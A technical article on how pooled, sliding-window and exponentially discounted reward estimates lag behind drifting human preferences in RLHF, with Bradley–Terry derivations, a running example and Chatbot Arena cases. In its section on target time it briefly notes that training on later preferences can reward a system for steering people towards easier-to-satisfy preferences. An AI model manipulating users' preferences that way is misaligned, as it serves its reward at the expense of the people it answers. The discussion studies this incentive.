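# Lag, bias and variance in pooled and recency-weighted reward estimates

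## Reward estimates from comparisons collected over time

A reward model is a function that scores answers, with higher scores for the answers people prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers of large language models fit a reward model to human choices and then train the language model to produce answers that score well. The choices come from comparisons in which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks one. Large records of comparisons take months or years to build up, and people's preferences sometimes change in the meantime. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues found such changes in *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) when they gave participants the same kidney-allocation dilemmas several times within two weeks. An estimate fitted to the whole record therefore blends older and newer preferences, in proportions that depend on how much weight each comparison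 gets.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The standard model of such choices goes back to a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It gives every option a score and makes the probability of a choice depend only on the difference between two scores. Call that difference the reward gap and write it θ. The probability p that a person picks the second option over the first is then

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)), or, turned round, θ = log(p / (1 − p)).

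The right-hand side is the natural log of the odds of the choice. When the gap is 0, each option wins half the time. A gap of 1.10 corresponds to odds of three to one, or a 75% chance, and a gap of −1.10 to a 25% chance.

The probability that people prefer one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same amount to both leaves it unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences, in which the raw score has no absolute meaning. If people's opinions of both answers drift down by the same amount, the drift therefore can't be detected from the comparisons.

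Maximum likelihood, the usual way to fit the model, picks the θ that makes the recorded choices most probable. Suppose the second of two options wins s out of m comparisons. The log-likelihood is s log p + (m − s) log(1 − p), which peaks where p equals the observed share s/m. Seventy-five wins in a hundred give an estimated gap of 1.10. A full reward model replaces the single number θ with a neural network, which also scores answers that nobody has compared. Its training maximises the same kind of sum, with one term per comparison. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) describes this as the default objective for reward modelling in RLHF.

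### One likelihood, three sets of weights

None of this uses dates. To bring them in, let aᵢ be the age of comparison i, counted in periods back from the latest one, which has age 0. Let yᵢ be 1 if the second option won and 0 if it lost, and let k(a) be the weight of a comparison of age a. The weighted log-likelihood is

L(θ) = Σᵢ k(aᵢ) · [yᵢ log p + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − p)].

Setting its derivative to zero gives p = Σᵢ k(aᵢ) yᵢ / Σᵢ k(aᵢ). So for a single pair, the fitted probability is the weighted share of wins, and the estimated gap is the log-odds of that share. Only the relative sizes of the weights affect the estimate. Most practical work uses one of three choices of k.

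| Estimate | Weight at age a | What the analyst sets |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 1 | nothing |
| Sliding window | 1 if a < w, otherwise 0 | the length w, in periods |
| Exponential discounting | γ^a | the factor γ, between 0 and 1 |

With weekly periods and γ = 0.95, a comparison loses half its weight in about thirteen and a half weeks and has 7% left after a year. A 26-week window gives full weight to every comparison from the last half year and drops the rest. Exponential weighting approaches the pooled fit as γ approaches 1, and the window matches it when w reaches the length of the record. *When People Change their Mind* (Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke, 2019) compares the same three weightings for recommender systems, but its estimate is a weighted average of logged responses and doesn't involve log-odds. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) applies the exponential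 version to fine-tuning language models.

The weights need not favour the latest data. Bong, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model*, centre the weights on any chosen date and let them decrease with distance from it in either direction, so an estimate for the middle of the record uses comparisons from before and after. At the latest date there are no later comparisons to use, which causes most of the problems with lag.

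Most current pipelines pool comparisons. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) describes the common practice as training a single reward model on aggregated preference data, and Son and colleagues object that algorithms which ignore drift give outdated comparisons as much weight as fresh ones. Leaderboards also pool. Chatbot Arena is a public site where visitors compare answers from two anonymous language models and vote for one. The research organisation LMSYS started it, and a company first called LMArena and then Arena now runs it. The site began with Elo, the chess rating system, which adjusts ratings after every game and so gives recent games more weight. The ratings fluctuated too much, so LMSYS began averaging them over 1,000 random reorderings of the votes, which removed most of the effect of dates. Late in 2023 it switched to a Bradley–Terry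 fit on the full history, in which order has no effect. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the post announcing the switch, justifies it on the grounds that most of the models are static. That is reasonable, but a win rate also depends on the voters, who can change even when the models do not. The minimal example in *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's open-source package behind the leaderboard, loads the two models and the winner from each record but not the date.

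### How a preference can move

The harm from pooling depends on how θ changes over time. Under steady drift, the gap moves by the same amount δ in the same direction every period. Under random-walk drift, each period adds an independent random step with mean zero and variance q. These steps partly cancel, so the typical distance from the starting point grows only with the square root of the elapsed time. For example, a steady drift of 0.02 a week adds up to 2.0 over a hundred weeks, while a random walk whose typical weekly step is also 0.02 (q = 0.0004) typically ends up about 0.2 from where it began. Under a sudden change, the gap holds one value up to some date and another from then on, as when a news event shifts what readers care about.

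Random walks are a natural model here because of older work on ranking sports teams. Bong and colleagues cite a line of this work, dating back to the 1990s, that models team strengths as hidden states that change from round to round, and a random walk is the simplest rule for such change. Other analyses make weaker assumptions. Jagerman and colleagues only cap how much the quantity they estimate can change per unit of time, which rules out jumps. Son and colleagues cap the total change over the record and allow all of it to happen on one day.

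Jagerman and colleagues treat smooth change as the natural condition of human attitudes, citing psychology experiments that found gradual changes of taste. *PEARL* (2026), a paper on the selective forgetting of outdated preferences, uses an instantaneous flip in its main experiments but acknowledges that real drift is "typically gradual". It adds a test in which the rewards of three quarters of the users move in equal steps to their opposites over three rounds of training and then stay there. Real records may well contain a mixture of patterns, and an estimator tuned to one pattern can do badly on another.

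### Changed preferences and changed samples

The share of people who pick the second option can rise even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose one group of raters picks it 20% of the time and another group 70%, and neither rate changes. If the first group supplies 90% of the comparisons at the start and 20% at the end, the overall share rises from 25% to 60%. The same arithmetic applies when the prompts shift from poems to coding questions, or when newer models write different answers from older ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists annotator drift, where labels change over time, and unusual outputs from the model in training as separate common sources of error in preference data. It recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits for annotator drift, and further rounds of data collection for unusual outputs.

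Chatbot Arena has had several cases in which data from different periods may not be comparable. In 2023 the March release of GPT-4 was rated 1201 and the June release 1152, but the site had retired the March release when the June one arrived, so their votes came from different months. LMSYS suggested that a shift in users and prompts might explain the gap, and put the March release back online so that people could judge both at once. Its win rates held up over 1,000 new votes, which counts against that explanation. In 2025 the proportion of prompts labelled as instruction-following fell sharply, and LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* attributes most of the fall to a new classifier that applied the label more strictly. In May 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site began to count votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into blind comparisons. These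 chats had longer and harder prompts, and voters tended to favour the answer on the left.

Discounting by age treats all of these as changes in preferences. It tracks the new mix but gives less weight to evidence that is still good. If the mix has changed and the preferences have not, it is better to keep the old comparisons and correct for the mix. Arena did this for the converted chats by adding terms to the Bradley–Terry fit that absorb the new biases. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* describes how it also reweights votes to offset how often it shows each model. A comparison's weight in the likelihood can therefore be the product of one weight for age and one for sampling.

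Separating the two causes after the fact takes a lot of data. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analyzed 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed, tracking the same voters over time and looking separately at different languages and the periods between interface changes. The share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. But among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. A harsher standard applied equally to both answers cancels out of the difference between their rewards, so a reward gap fitted to the votes that picked a winner could stay flat, on average over these pairs, while the judges became steadily harder to please.

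### The target time

Lag is an error only relative to a target time, the moment whose preferences the estimate should describe. A fit that describes last spring's preferences is out of date if the target is today, but exactly right if the target is last spring. The present is the obvious target, but the estimate could also be meant to describe preferences at the start of the record or their average over the whole record.

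Statistics cannot settle which point in time a reward estimate should target. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of Alice, who asks an assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food for the sake of her health, and later tells it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant would refuse the order if it targeted her reward at the start of the record, and place it if it targeted her present reward. The mathematics is the same whichever wish should take priority, and Carroll and colleagues conclude that picking one is a normative choice.

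The argument for estimating present preferences is that today's users are the ones who get the answers. Son and colleagues target the present for roughly this reason, but they note that people will use the finished model some time after its training. Even a perfect estimate of present preferences starts to go out of date on the day of release. The argument against is that the system may have helped cause the change in preferences. Training that always follows people's later preferences can reward a system for steering them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Using preferences from the start of the record removes the most direct form of that incentive, but it holds people to views they have given up. For example, Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that keeps encouraging the unhealthy thought patterns its client endorsed at the outset.

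Averaging makes most sense if the differences between dates are noise. Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI system should follow the earlier preference, the later one, their average or none of these, and answer that it depends on why the preference changed. Reconsideration is a reason to follow the later preference and fatigue is not, but both can produce the same record of choices.

Raters usually judge an answer as soon as they have read it, but their judgement may change later. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026), eight people rated conversations with language models straight away and again after a related event, such as a booking confirmation. Their ratings of trust changed the second time, mostly downwards. Eight participants and 71 follow-ups provide only weak evidence, but the result suggests that "today's preferences" can still mean either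 the first reaction or the later verdict. Below, the term refers by default to the reactions that raters actually gave in the latest period of the record.

### A running example

Suppose people compare two styles of answer 100 times a week for 104 weeks. The data volume n is 100 per period, and the full record holds 10,400 comparisons. The prompts, answers and pool of raters stay the same, so only the preference changes. It drifts steadily with δ = 0.02, so the reward gap in favour of the second style in week t is −1.56 + 0.02 × (t − 1).

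| Week | Reward gap | Share preferring the second style |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.56 | 17% |
| 27 | −1.04 | 26% |
| 53 | −0.52 | 37% |
| 79 | 0.00 | 50% |
| 104 | +0.50 | 62% |

A constant weekly drift in log-odds raises the share by about 0.3 percentage points at the start and about 0.5 when opinion is evenly split. With only 100 comparisons a week, either change would be hard to notice from one week to the next.

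The better style depends on the target time. In the last week the true gap is +0.50, so a language model trained to please people at that point should use the second style. The gap is −1.56 in the first week and averages −0.53 over the two years, so the first style is better for either of those targets.

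## Which point in time each estimate describes, and how far it lags

In the last week of the running example, 62% of raters prefer the second style, but for most of the 104 weeks a majority preferred the first. Any estimate for the last week that uses older data partly reflects those earlier preferences. The size of this effect depends largely on the mean age of the data.

### Mean age

If the same number of comparisons arrives every period, the mean age is

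A = Σ a·k(a) / Σ k(a),

where k(a) is again the weight at age a. In a pool of T periods, the ages run from 0 to T − 1 and all count equally, so the mean age is (T − 1)/2. By the same reasoning, a window of w periods has a mean age of (w − 1)/2. Under exponential discounting, the weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ) on a long record, and the ages times their weights add up to γ/(1 − γ)². Dividing the second sum by the first gives γ/(1 − γ).

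With the settings used so far, the mean age is 51.5 weeks for the pool, 12.5 weeks for a 26-week window and 19 weeks for discounting with γ = 0.95. The last figure assumes an infinitely long record. A record of T periods reduces it by Tγ^T/(1 − γ^T), to 18.5 weeks here.

Forecasters have long used the same quantity. Nau (2014) calls it the average age in *Forecasting with moving averages*, a set of Duke University course notes, and compares it to a centre of mass, the point where a line would balance if the weights were solid bars standing on it. Nau's formulas are (m + 1)/2 for an average of m terms and 1/α for exponential smoothing, where α is 1 − γ. Both are one period larger than the formulas above because forecasters count ages back from the next period.

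A window of w weeks and an exponential weighting have the same mean age when w = (1 + γ)/(1 − γ), so γ = 0.95 corresponds to a 39-week window. The exponential weighting puts 5% of its weight on the latest week, compared with 2.6% for the window, but it also puts 14% on comparisons too old for the window to include. Half of its weight falls on the latest 13 or 14 weeks, so its half-life is much shorter than its mean age.

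### Lag under steady drift

Suppose the gap is θ now and has been rising by δ per period. At age a it was θ − δa. The weighted average of those past gaps is θ − δA, so the lag bias is δ times the mean age. (The fit actually averages choices, not gaps. The difference is small unless the gap has moved a long way across the data, and the running example below shows its size.)

This comes to δ(T − 1)/2 for the pool, half of all the drift since the record began. A pooled estimate therefore moves in the right direction at half the speed of the preference, and the gap between them grows as long as the drift lasts. *Finite-Cadence Refresh Equilibria for Streaming Prior-Anchored Ridge* (Singh, 2026) starts from the same observation about regression on streaming data, that an estimator accumulates lag if it never discards or down-weights old data. An estimate from a window or an exponential weighting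 falls behind at first and then lags by a constant amount. With δ = 0.02, that lag is 0.25 for the 26-week window and 0.38 for γ = 0.95, while the pooled estimate is already 1.03 behind after 104 weeks.

Paul Jensen's University of Texas course notes, *Forecasting Theory*, illustrate this lag with a simulated series that rises by 1 per period between periods 20 and 30. The more slowly an exponential average discounts old data, the further it lags behind the trend. Jensen also shows that a window average and an exponential average tuned to be equally noisy lag equally behind a trend, so neither has an advantage under steady drift. Estimates also lag at turning points. When Nau smooths a cyclical series of about a hundred observations with a 19-term average, the forecasts turn about 10 periods after the data do.

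The delay between data collection and use adds to the lag. If the estimate stays fixed for h more periods while drift continues, the bias grows to δ(A + h). Half a year after the last comparison in the running example, the 26-week window would be 0.77 behind and the pool 1.55. About two thirds of the window's bias would come from the delay, which a shorter window could not remove. Keswani and colleagues looked for this kind of ageing by training a model on each participant's answers from one session and testing it on answers from later sessions. For one group of participants, performance got worse over time in three of four settings, although the trend for models trained on the second session narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06).

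Steady drift can't continue forever, and *PEARL* leaves it out of its experiments as unrealistic, on the grounds that preferences settle after a transition. The formula still holds during the transition. Afterwards, the lag shrinks at a rate that depends on the weighting. If the drift stopped m periods ago, the lag under discounting is its old value times γ^m. The window's lag is δ(w − m)(w − m − 1)/(2w), which reaches zero once only one period from the transition remains in the window. The pool's lag is its old value times T/(T + m), where T is the number of periods up to the stop. If the preference in the running example settles at +0.50 after week 104, then thirteen weeks later the window lags by 0.06, discounting by about 0.19 and the pool by 0.92. The pool would need another two years of stable preferences to halve its error.

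### Bounds that need only a speed limit

Jagerman and colleagues reach nearly the same expressions from their cap on the rate of change alone, without assuming that the drift is steady or even that it keeps going in one direction. If the cap is c per time step, their bounds on the bias, in the notation used here, are

- c(T − 1)/2 for the pool,
- c(w − 1)/2 for the window,
- cγ / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ^T)) for exponential discounting.

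The proof assumes that one logged response arrives at each time step. Once corrected for how the old recommender chose items, each response is an unbiased measurement of the value at the time it was logged. Because of the speed limit, the expected value of a corrected response of age a differs from the current value by at most c·a. Averaging these limits with the estimator's weights shows that its bias is at most c times the weighted mean age of the responses.

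The bound for discounting replaces the sum of the weighted ages with its limit on an infinite record. The limit is always larger than the sum, so the bound is valid, but it is loose when the record is short. With a single observation of age 0 there is no lag, yet at γ = 0.95 the bound is 380c. After 104 periods the bound is 19.1c, compared with an exact mean age of 18.5. As T grows, 1 − γ^T tends to 1 and the bound approaches cγ/(1 − γ).

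*Unimodal Bandits* (2014), a paper on algorithms that choose repeatedly between options with unknown rewards, bounds the sliding window's bias by the maximum rate of change times the full window length. This treats every observation as if it were as old as the oldest one. Jagerman and colleagues later averaged over the observations' ages, which gives a bound about half as large.

These bounds are worst cases. Steady drift at the maximum speed reaches the bounds for the pool and the window exactly. If the value rises and falls within the window, the changes partly cancel and the bias is smaller. The bounds are for the average reward of a recommender, on a scale from 0 to 1. They also apply to the share of wins in a single pair, since that share is a weighted average of outcomes too, but they do not apply directly to log-odds. A drift of δ in the gap moves the share by at most δ/4, because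 the curve that turns gaps into probabilities is never steeper than one quarter. In the running example, c is therefore at most half a percentage point a week.

### Growing and uneven data volume

So far we have assumed that every period supplies the same number of comparisons. If the period at age a supplies n(a) comparisons, its total weight is n(a)·k(a), and the mean age becomes Σ a·n(a)·k(a) / Σ n(a)·k(a). A pool can therefore have a fairly low mean age without any discounting if most of its data are recent.

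Suppose the volume grows by a fraction g each period. Going back one period divides the volume by 1 + g, so n(a) is proportional to (1 + g)^(−a). These are the weights of exponential discounting with γ = 1/(1 + g), so the mean age is γ/(1 − γ) = 1/g. If volume grows by 5% a week, a long pooled record has a mean age of 20 weeks, and its lag under steady drift stops growing.

The mean age approaches 1/g only when the record is long. On a record of T periods, it is 1/g − T/((1 + g)^T − 1). If volume grows 1% a week, it nearly triples over the two years of the running example, but the mean age is still 42.7 weeks, compared with 51.5 weeks for constant volume and 100 weeks in the long run. At 5% growth, the mean age is 19.3 weeks, close to the limit of 20, but by the end of the two years the project is collecting about 150 times as many comparisons a week as at the start. Few projects could sustain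 that growth, so in most real records growth shortens the lag of a pool without removing it.

When data volume grows, older weeks already carry less weight because they contain less data, and discounting reduces their weight further. The combined weekly factor is γ/(1 + g), so with γ = 0.95 and 5% weekly growth the mean age is 9.5 weeks, compared with 19 at constant volume. Shrinking volume has the opposite effect. If volume falls by 5% a week and γ = 0.95, the two effects cancel exactly, so every week has the same total weight and the recency-weighted estimate lags as much as a pool with constant volume.

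Single campaigns can matter even more than trends. If a company gathers 5,000 comparisons in one launch week and then 100 a week for a year, the pooled mean age is 38 weeks, although the middle of the record is only 26 weeks back. A 52-week window that has just dropped the launch week has a mean age of 25.5 weeks. The windowed estimate would jump when the launch week left the window, even if nobody's preferences had changed.

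The lag also depends on whether the window is defined by a length of time or a number of comparisons. Jagerman and colleagues define theirs by number of observations. If the weekly volume doubles, a window with a fixed number of comparisons covers half as many weeks, so its lag under a given weekly drift roughly halves.

Old data can also enter a fit through its starting point. Singh studies regressions that pull each new solution towards an earlier one, called the anchor. In every direction of the data, the result's error is a weighted average of the new fit's error and the anchor's. Mean ages combine the same way. If the new fit has a mean age of 12.5 weeks, and an anchor with a mean age of 64.5 weeks gets a fifth of the weight, the result has a mean age of 22.9 weeks. Singh's method updates the anchor every 10 steps by default to keep it from becoming outdated.

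### After a sudden change

Suppose the preference changed all at once, m periods ago, after T periods at its old level. The estimate has moved toward the new level by a fraction equal to the share of its weight on data from after the change. This share is m/(T + m) for the pool, m/w for the window, up to a maximum of 1, and 1 − γ^m for discounting on a long record. *Exponentially Weighted Moving Models* (2024) states the forgetting factor as a half-life, which is H = −log 2 / log γ in the notation used here. Discounting on a long record completes half of the adjustment in that time.

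| Estimate | Share of the change after m weeks | Weeks to half | Weeks to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool, 104 weeks before the change | m/(104 + m) | 104 | 1,976 |
| Window, w = 26 | m/26 | 13 | 24.7 |
| Window, w = 39 | m/39 | 19.5 | 37.1 |
| Discounting, γ = 0.95 | 1 − 0.95^m | 13.5 | 58.4 |

The pool needs 38 years to complete 95% of the adjustment. Discounting with γ = 0.95 gets halfway about as fast as the 26-week window but takes more than twice as long to reach 95%. Compared with the 39-week window, which has the same mean age, discounting is ahead for about the first 31 weeks and behind after that. Which of the two is faster depends on whether the developer cares more about a quick first response or about removing the old preference completely, which only the window does.

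For the window and for discounting, the mean age equals the total lag after a jump. The total lag is the fraction of the change still missing from the estimate each week, summed over the weeks after the jump. For a window of w weeks, the missing fractions are (w − 1)/w, (w − 2)/w and so on, which add up to (w − 1)/2. For discounting, they are γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ). The 39-week window and γ = 0.95 therefore have the same total lag, but discounting spreads it over a longer time. For the pool, the total grows without limit.

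The total squared lag depends on whether the target moves suddenly or gradually, although the total unsquared lag does not. *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points* (Khodadadian, 2026) measures a target's movement by the sum of its squared steps, so a move of size v counts as v² if made in one jump and v²/N if spread evenly over N steps. In the simplest case of the paper's model, the tracker is an exponential average. With γ = 0.95, if the running example's whole rise of 2.06 happens in one jump, the squared lags over all later weeks add up to about 39. If it happens in 103 equal steps, they add up to about 12. The paper's bound on this part of the error is the sum of squared steps divided by (1 − γ)². It is close to exact for steady drift but very loose for a single jump, where it allows 400v² and the true total is about 10v², so it is little help in judging how badly discounting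 handles one abrupt change.

The shares in the table give the exact adjustment in the share of wins, but the adjustment in log-odds can be faster or slower, depending on the direction of the change. Suppose support for the second answer jumps from 50% to 95%, which moves the log-odds gap from 0 to 2.94. Once half of the weight is on new data, the fitted share is 72.5%, which is a gap of 0.97 and only a third of the way. For a drop from 95% to 50%, the same 72.5% is already two thirds of the way. A reward estimate therefore lags more when a preference becomes nearly unanimous than when it stops being so.

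### Lag under random-walk drift

Under random-walk drift, the preference is as likely to have moved up as down, so the lag averages to zero over many possible histories. The estimate is still off in any one history, so the useful measure is the mean squared lag.

Let S(j) be the share of the weight on comparisons that are at least j periods old. The random step between j and j − 1 periods ago is missing from exactly those comparisons, so the estimate lacks a share S(j) of that step. The steps are independent and each has variance q, so the mean squared lag is the sum of their squared contributions, q·Σ S(j)², over j = 1, 2, 3, ….

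For a window, S(j) = (w − j)/w. The sum of the squares 1² + 2² + … + (w − 1)² is (w − 1)w(2w − 1)/6, and dividing by w² gives

mean squared lag = q(w − 1)(2w − 1)/(6w).

The pool follows the same formula with T in place of w. For discounting on a long record, S(j) = γ^j, and the sum of γ², γ⁴, γ⁶ and so on gives

mean squared lag = qγ²/(1 − γ²).

The same shares S(j) also give the results for a jump and for steady drift. If the reward jumped m periods ago, the estimate is still missing a fraction S(m) of the jump. Under steady drift every step equals δ, so the lag is δ·Σ S(j). That sum equals the mean age because a comparison of age a appears in a of its terms.

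When q = 0.0004, a typical weekly step is again 0.02. The typical lag (the square root of the mean squared lag) is then 0.06 for both the 26-week window and γ = 0.95, and 0.12 for the 104-week pool. Under steady drift with steps of the same size, the lags were 0.25 for the 26-week window, 0.38 for γ = 0.95 and 1.03 for the 104-week pool. Knowing the size of the weekly step therefore isn't enough to tell how far behind the estimate is.

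On a long record, the pooled estimate's mean squared lag is close to qT/3, so its typical lag is nearly three fifths of the random walk's typical distance from its starting point. Here too, the typical lag grows without limit, but only with the square root of time.

Under random-walk drift, discounting has a somewhat smaller mean squared lag than a window of equal mean age. The lag is 9.3q for γ = 0.95 and 12.5q for the 39-week window, and the ratio is three to four for long memories. This fits a classic result by the economist John Muth, described in QuantEcon's online lecture *Reverse Engineering a la Muth*. In 1960 Muth asked what kind of process would make Milton Friedman's adaptive expectations, an exponentially weighted average of past values, the best possible forecast. His answer was a random walk observed with independent noise, which is close to the situation of an analyst with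 weekly comparisons and a randomly drifting preference. Exponential weights have no such justification for steady drift or a rare jump.

### Estimates that match no date

Under steady drift, a lagging estimate describes some earlier date fairly well, but after a jump it may not describe any date at all. Suppose raters choose the second answer 25% of the time for a year and 75% of the time the following year. The pooled share is 50%, which implies a reward gap of zero, the same result as if raters had chosen at random for both years. A developer would conclude that raters don't care which answer they get, but they had a clear preference in every week of the record. Son and colleagues point out that methods that assume a constant reward treat changes of this kind as label noise.

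Gradual reversals are less extreme, but the mean age of the data no longer gives the date that the pooled estimate describes. Suppose the gap rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the first half of the record and returns to 0 over the second half. The pooled gap is 0.49. The mean age corresponds to the middle of the record, when the gap was 1, and the target time is the end, when it is 0. The gap was 0.49 about a quarter and three quarters of the way through the record, but the pooled fit doesn't identify either date.

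A gap that changes gradually must equal its pooled estimate at some point in the record, because an average lies between the lowest and highest values. With several gaps, those points can differ. Suppose one gap rises from 0 to 1 in the first half of the record and then stays there, while another stays at 0 in the first half and rises to 1 in the second. The pooled estimates are about 0.73 and 0.24, which the gaps reach 37% and 62% of the way through the record, respectively. A language model trained on these estimates would be optimized for a combination of preferences that raters never held at any one time, even though both preferences changed slowly and neither reversed.

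### The running example in the last week

The table compares each estimate's average value in week 104, leaving out random variation in individual choices. The last column applies the bounds of Jagerman and colleagues, assuming the share changes by at most half a percentage point a week.

| Estimate | Mean age in weeks | Reward gap | Share preferring the second style | Error in points | Bound in points |
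|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0 | +0.50 | 62% | – | – |
| Window, w = 26 | 12.5 | +0.25 | 56% | 6.1 | 6.3 |
| Discounting, γ = 0.95 | 18.5 | +0.13 | 53% | 9.0 | 9.5 |
| Pool | 51.5 | −0.49 | 38% | 24.2 | 25.8 |

The pooled estimate ranks the two styles in the wrong order, so training on it would push a language model towards the style that most current users like less. The windowed and discounted estimates understate the present preference but rank the styles correctly. The true preference crossed zero in week 79. If the drift continued at the same rate, the pooled gap would not reach zero until week 157, because the record would not contain as much evidence for the second style as against it until then. The pooled ranking would be wrong for a year and a half, and by the end of that time 83% of raters would prefer the second style. The 26-week window gives the wrong ranking for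 about three months.

The mean-age formula predicts a pooled gap of 0.50 − 1.03 = −0.53, the plain average of the 104 weekly gaps. The fit returns −0.49 because it averages the choices before taking the log-odds. The average share over the record is 38.0%, whereas a gap of −0.53 would correspond to 37.1%. The two differ because the curve that turns gaps into probabilities bends upwards below 50%, where most of this record lies, so weeks with a higher-than-average gap raise the share by more than weeks with a lower-than-average gap reduce it. The fitted gap exceeds the average gap by about (½ − p)·V, where p is the probability at the average gap and V is the variance of the true gap across the data. Here V is 0.36, and the formula gives 0.047, against an exact difference of 0.042. For the 26-week window the difference is only about 0.001, because the gap changes so little within half a year.

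*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyses this effect in general. It uses the term "hidden context" for any influence on people's choices that the reward model does not receive as an input, such as the day or month when preferences vary over time and the model ignores dates. The paper proves that a standard Bradley–Terry fit then ranks options by Borda count, which is an option's average probability of winning against the others. This ranking can differ from a ranking by average reward, because a small amount of very strong preference counts for much less in the fit than in the average. For instance, suppose the gap between two options is −1 for three quarters of a record and +4 for the last quarter. The average gap is +0.25, in favour of the second option, but raters chose that option only 45% of the time, so the pooled fit gives a gap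 of −0.21.

More data of the same kind doesn't remove the distortion from averaging choices. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) study a population whose members have different preferences, which leads to the same mathematics as a preference that differs between dates. In their simulations, the error of the pooled Bradley–Terry fit levelled off above zero as the sample grew. They correct for this with response times, since people tend to decide faster when they care more, and the correction works even if each anonymous person answers only once. With dated comparisons, an analyst who wants the average gap can use a simpler method, which is to estimate one gap per week and average the results. In the running example, this would give about −0.53. It removes the distortion but leaves the lag unchanged.

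The pool does much better with other targets. The pooled share is an unbiased estimate of the two-year average share of raters who preferred the second style. The pool also gives a very good estimate for the middle of the record. The true gap between weeks 52 and 53 was −0.53, so the error is 0.04 in the gap, or less than one percentage point in the share, and the estimate uses all 10,400 comparisons. Older and newer weeks at equal distances from the middle differ from it in opposite directions, and under steady drift these differences nearly cancel. The curvature leaves a small remainder, so the pool describes about week 54 or 55.

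## How noisy each estimate is

In the running example, only a fit to week 104 alone has no lag. That week has 100 choices, which gives the estimate a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of 0.21. The true gap is +0.50, so the estimate will usually fall between +0.1 and +0.9. Adding older comparisons reduces the random error by an amount that depends on their weights.

### The effective number of comparisons

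Assume for now that the choices are independent and that p stays constant. A single choice, scored 1 or 0, has variance p(1 − p). Multiplying it by a weight k multiplies its variance by k², so the weighted share of wins has variance

p(1 − p) · Σk² / (Σk)²,

where both sums run over all comparisons. A plain share of N comparisons has variance p(1 − p)/N. The weighted share is therefore as noisy as a plain share of

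N_eff = (Σk)² / Σk²

comparisons. This is the effective number of comparisons. For the pool and the window it is simply the number of comparisons used, nT and nw. For discounting on a long record, the weights add up to n/(1 − γ) and their squares to n/(1 − γ²), which gives

N_eff = n(1 + γ)/(1 − γ).

With n = 100 and γ = 0.95, the effective sample size is 3,900 for a very long record and 3,863 for one of 104 weeks. Another ten years of data at the same rate would therefore add only 37 effective comparisons. In *Online Bootstrap Inference for the Trend of Nonstationary Time Series*, Nagler, Brock and Palm (2026) note that for exponential smoothing in general, the effective sample size depends mainly on the smoothing parameter and hardly at all on the amount of data processed. Jagerman and colleagues derive the matching variance factors for recommender data, 1/w and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), assuming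 that every logged response is equally noisy. For choices between two answers, that assumption holds only while p stays roughly constant.

### Noise per comparison

The slope of the log-odds at p is 1/(p(1 − p)). Converting from share to gap multiplies the variance by the square of that slope, so

variance of the estimated gap ≈ σ² / N_eff, with σ² = 1/(p(1 − p)).

Since p(1 − p) is at most one quarter, σ² is at least 4. It is 5.3 when 75% of raters agree, 11 at 90%, 21 at 95% and 101 at 99%.

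Near-unanimous choices give the noisiest estimates, even though the share itself varies least there, because a small change in an extreme share is a large change in log-odds. If 95 of 100 raters pick the second answer and one of them switches, the estimated gap falls by 0.19, whereas one switched vote at an even split moves it by 0.04. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, liken such lopsided comparisons to a chess match between a world champion and a newbie, which reveals little about the ability of either. LMSYS accordingly concentrates its votes on models with similar performance. An analyst tracking one drifting preference can't choose more even comparisons. If the drift in the running example continued until the gap reached 2.0, each comparison would be more than twice as noisy as in week 104.

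Careless raters add another kind of noise. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models a rater's log-odds as an attention multiplier β times the difference the rater would see after careful thought. The noise per comparison about that difference is 1/(β²p(1 − p)), which is at least 16 when β is one half. The paper also reanalyses an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. Participants' slopes ranged from 0.45 to 2.70, so near an even split a choice by the most sensitive participant carried 36 times as much information as one by the least sensitive. Choices alone reveal only the product of attention and difference, so if raters gradually became inattentive, their preferences would appear to drift towards indifference. The minimum of 4 applies to the gap as expressed in choices, which combines preference and attention.

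### A window and a discount factor with equal variance

Set w = (1 + γ)/(1 − γ). The variance of the window is then

σ²/(nw) = σ²(1 − γ) / (n(1 + γ)),

which is exactly the variance of discounting on a long record. The same setting also equalises the mean ages, so under steady drift the 39-week window and γ = 0.95 have both the same variance and the same lag, and a developer has no statistical reason to prefer either. Solved for γ, the match is γ = (w − 1)/(w + 1).

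This match does not hold for every weighting. For example, a fit whose weights fall in a straight line from the latest week to zero at an age of 52 weeks has the same variance as a 39.4-week window. Its mean age is only 17 weeks, compared with 19.2 for that window, so it lags about a ninth less.

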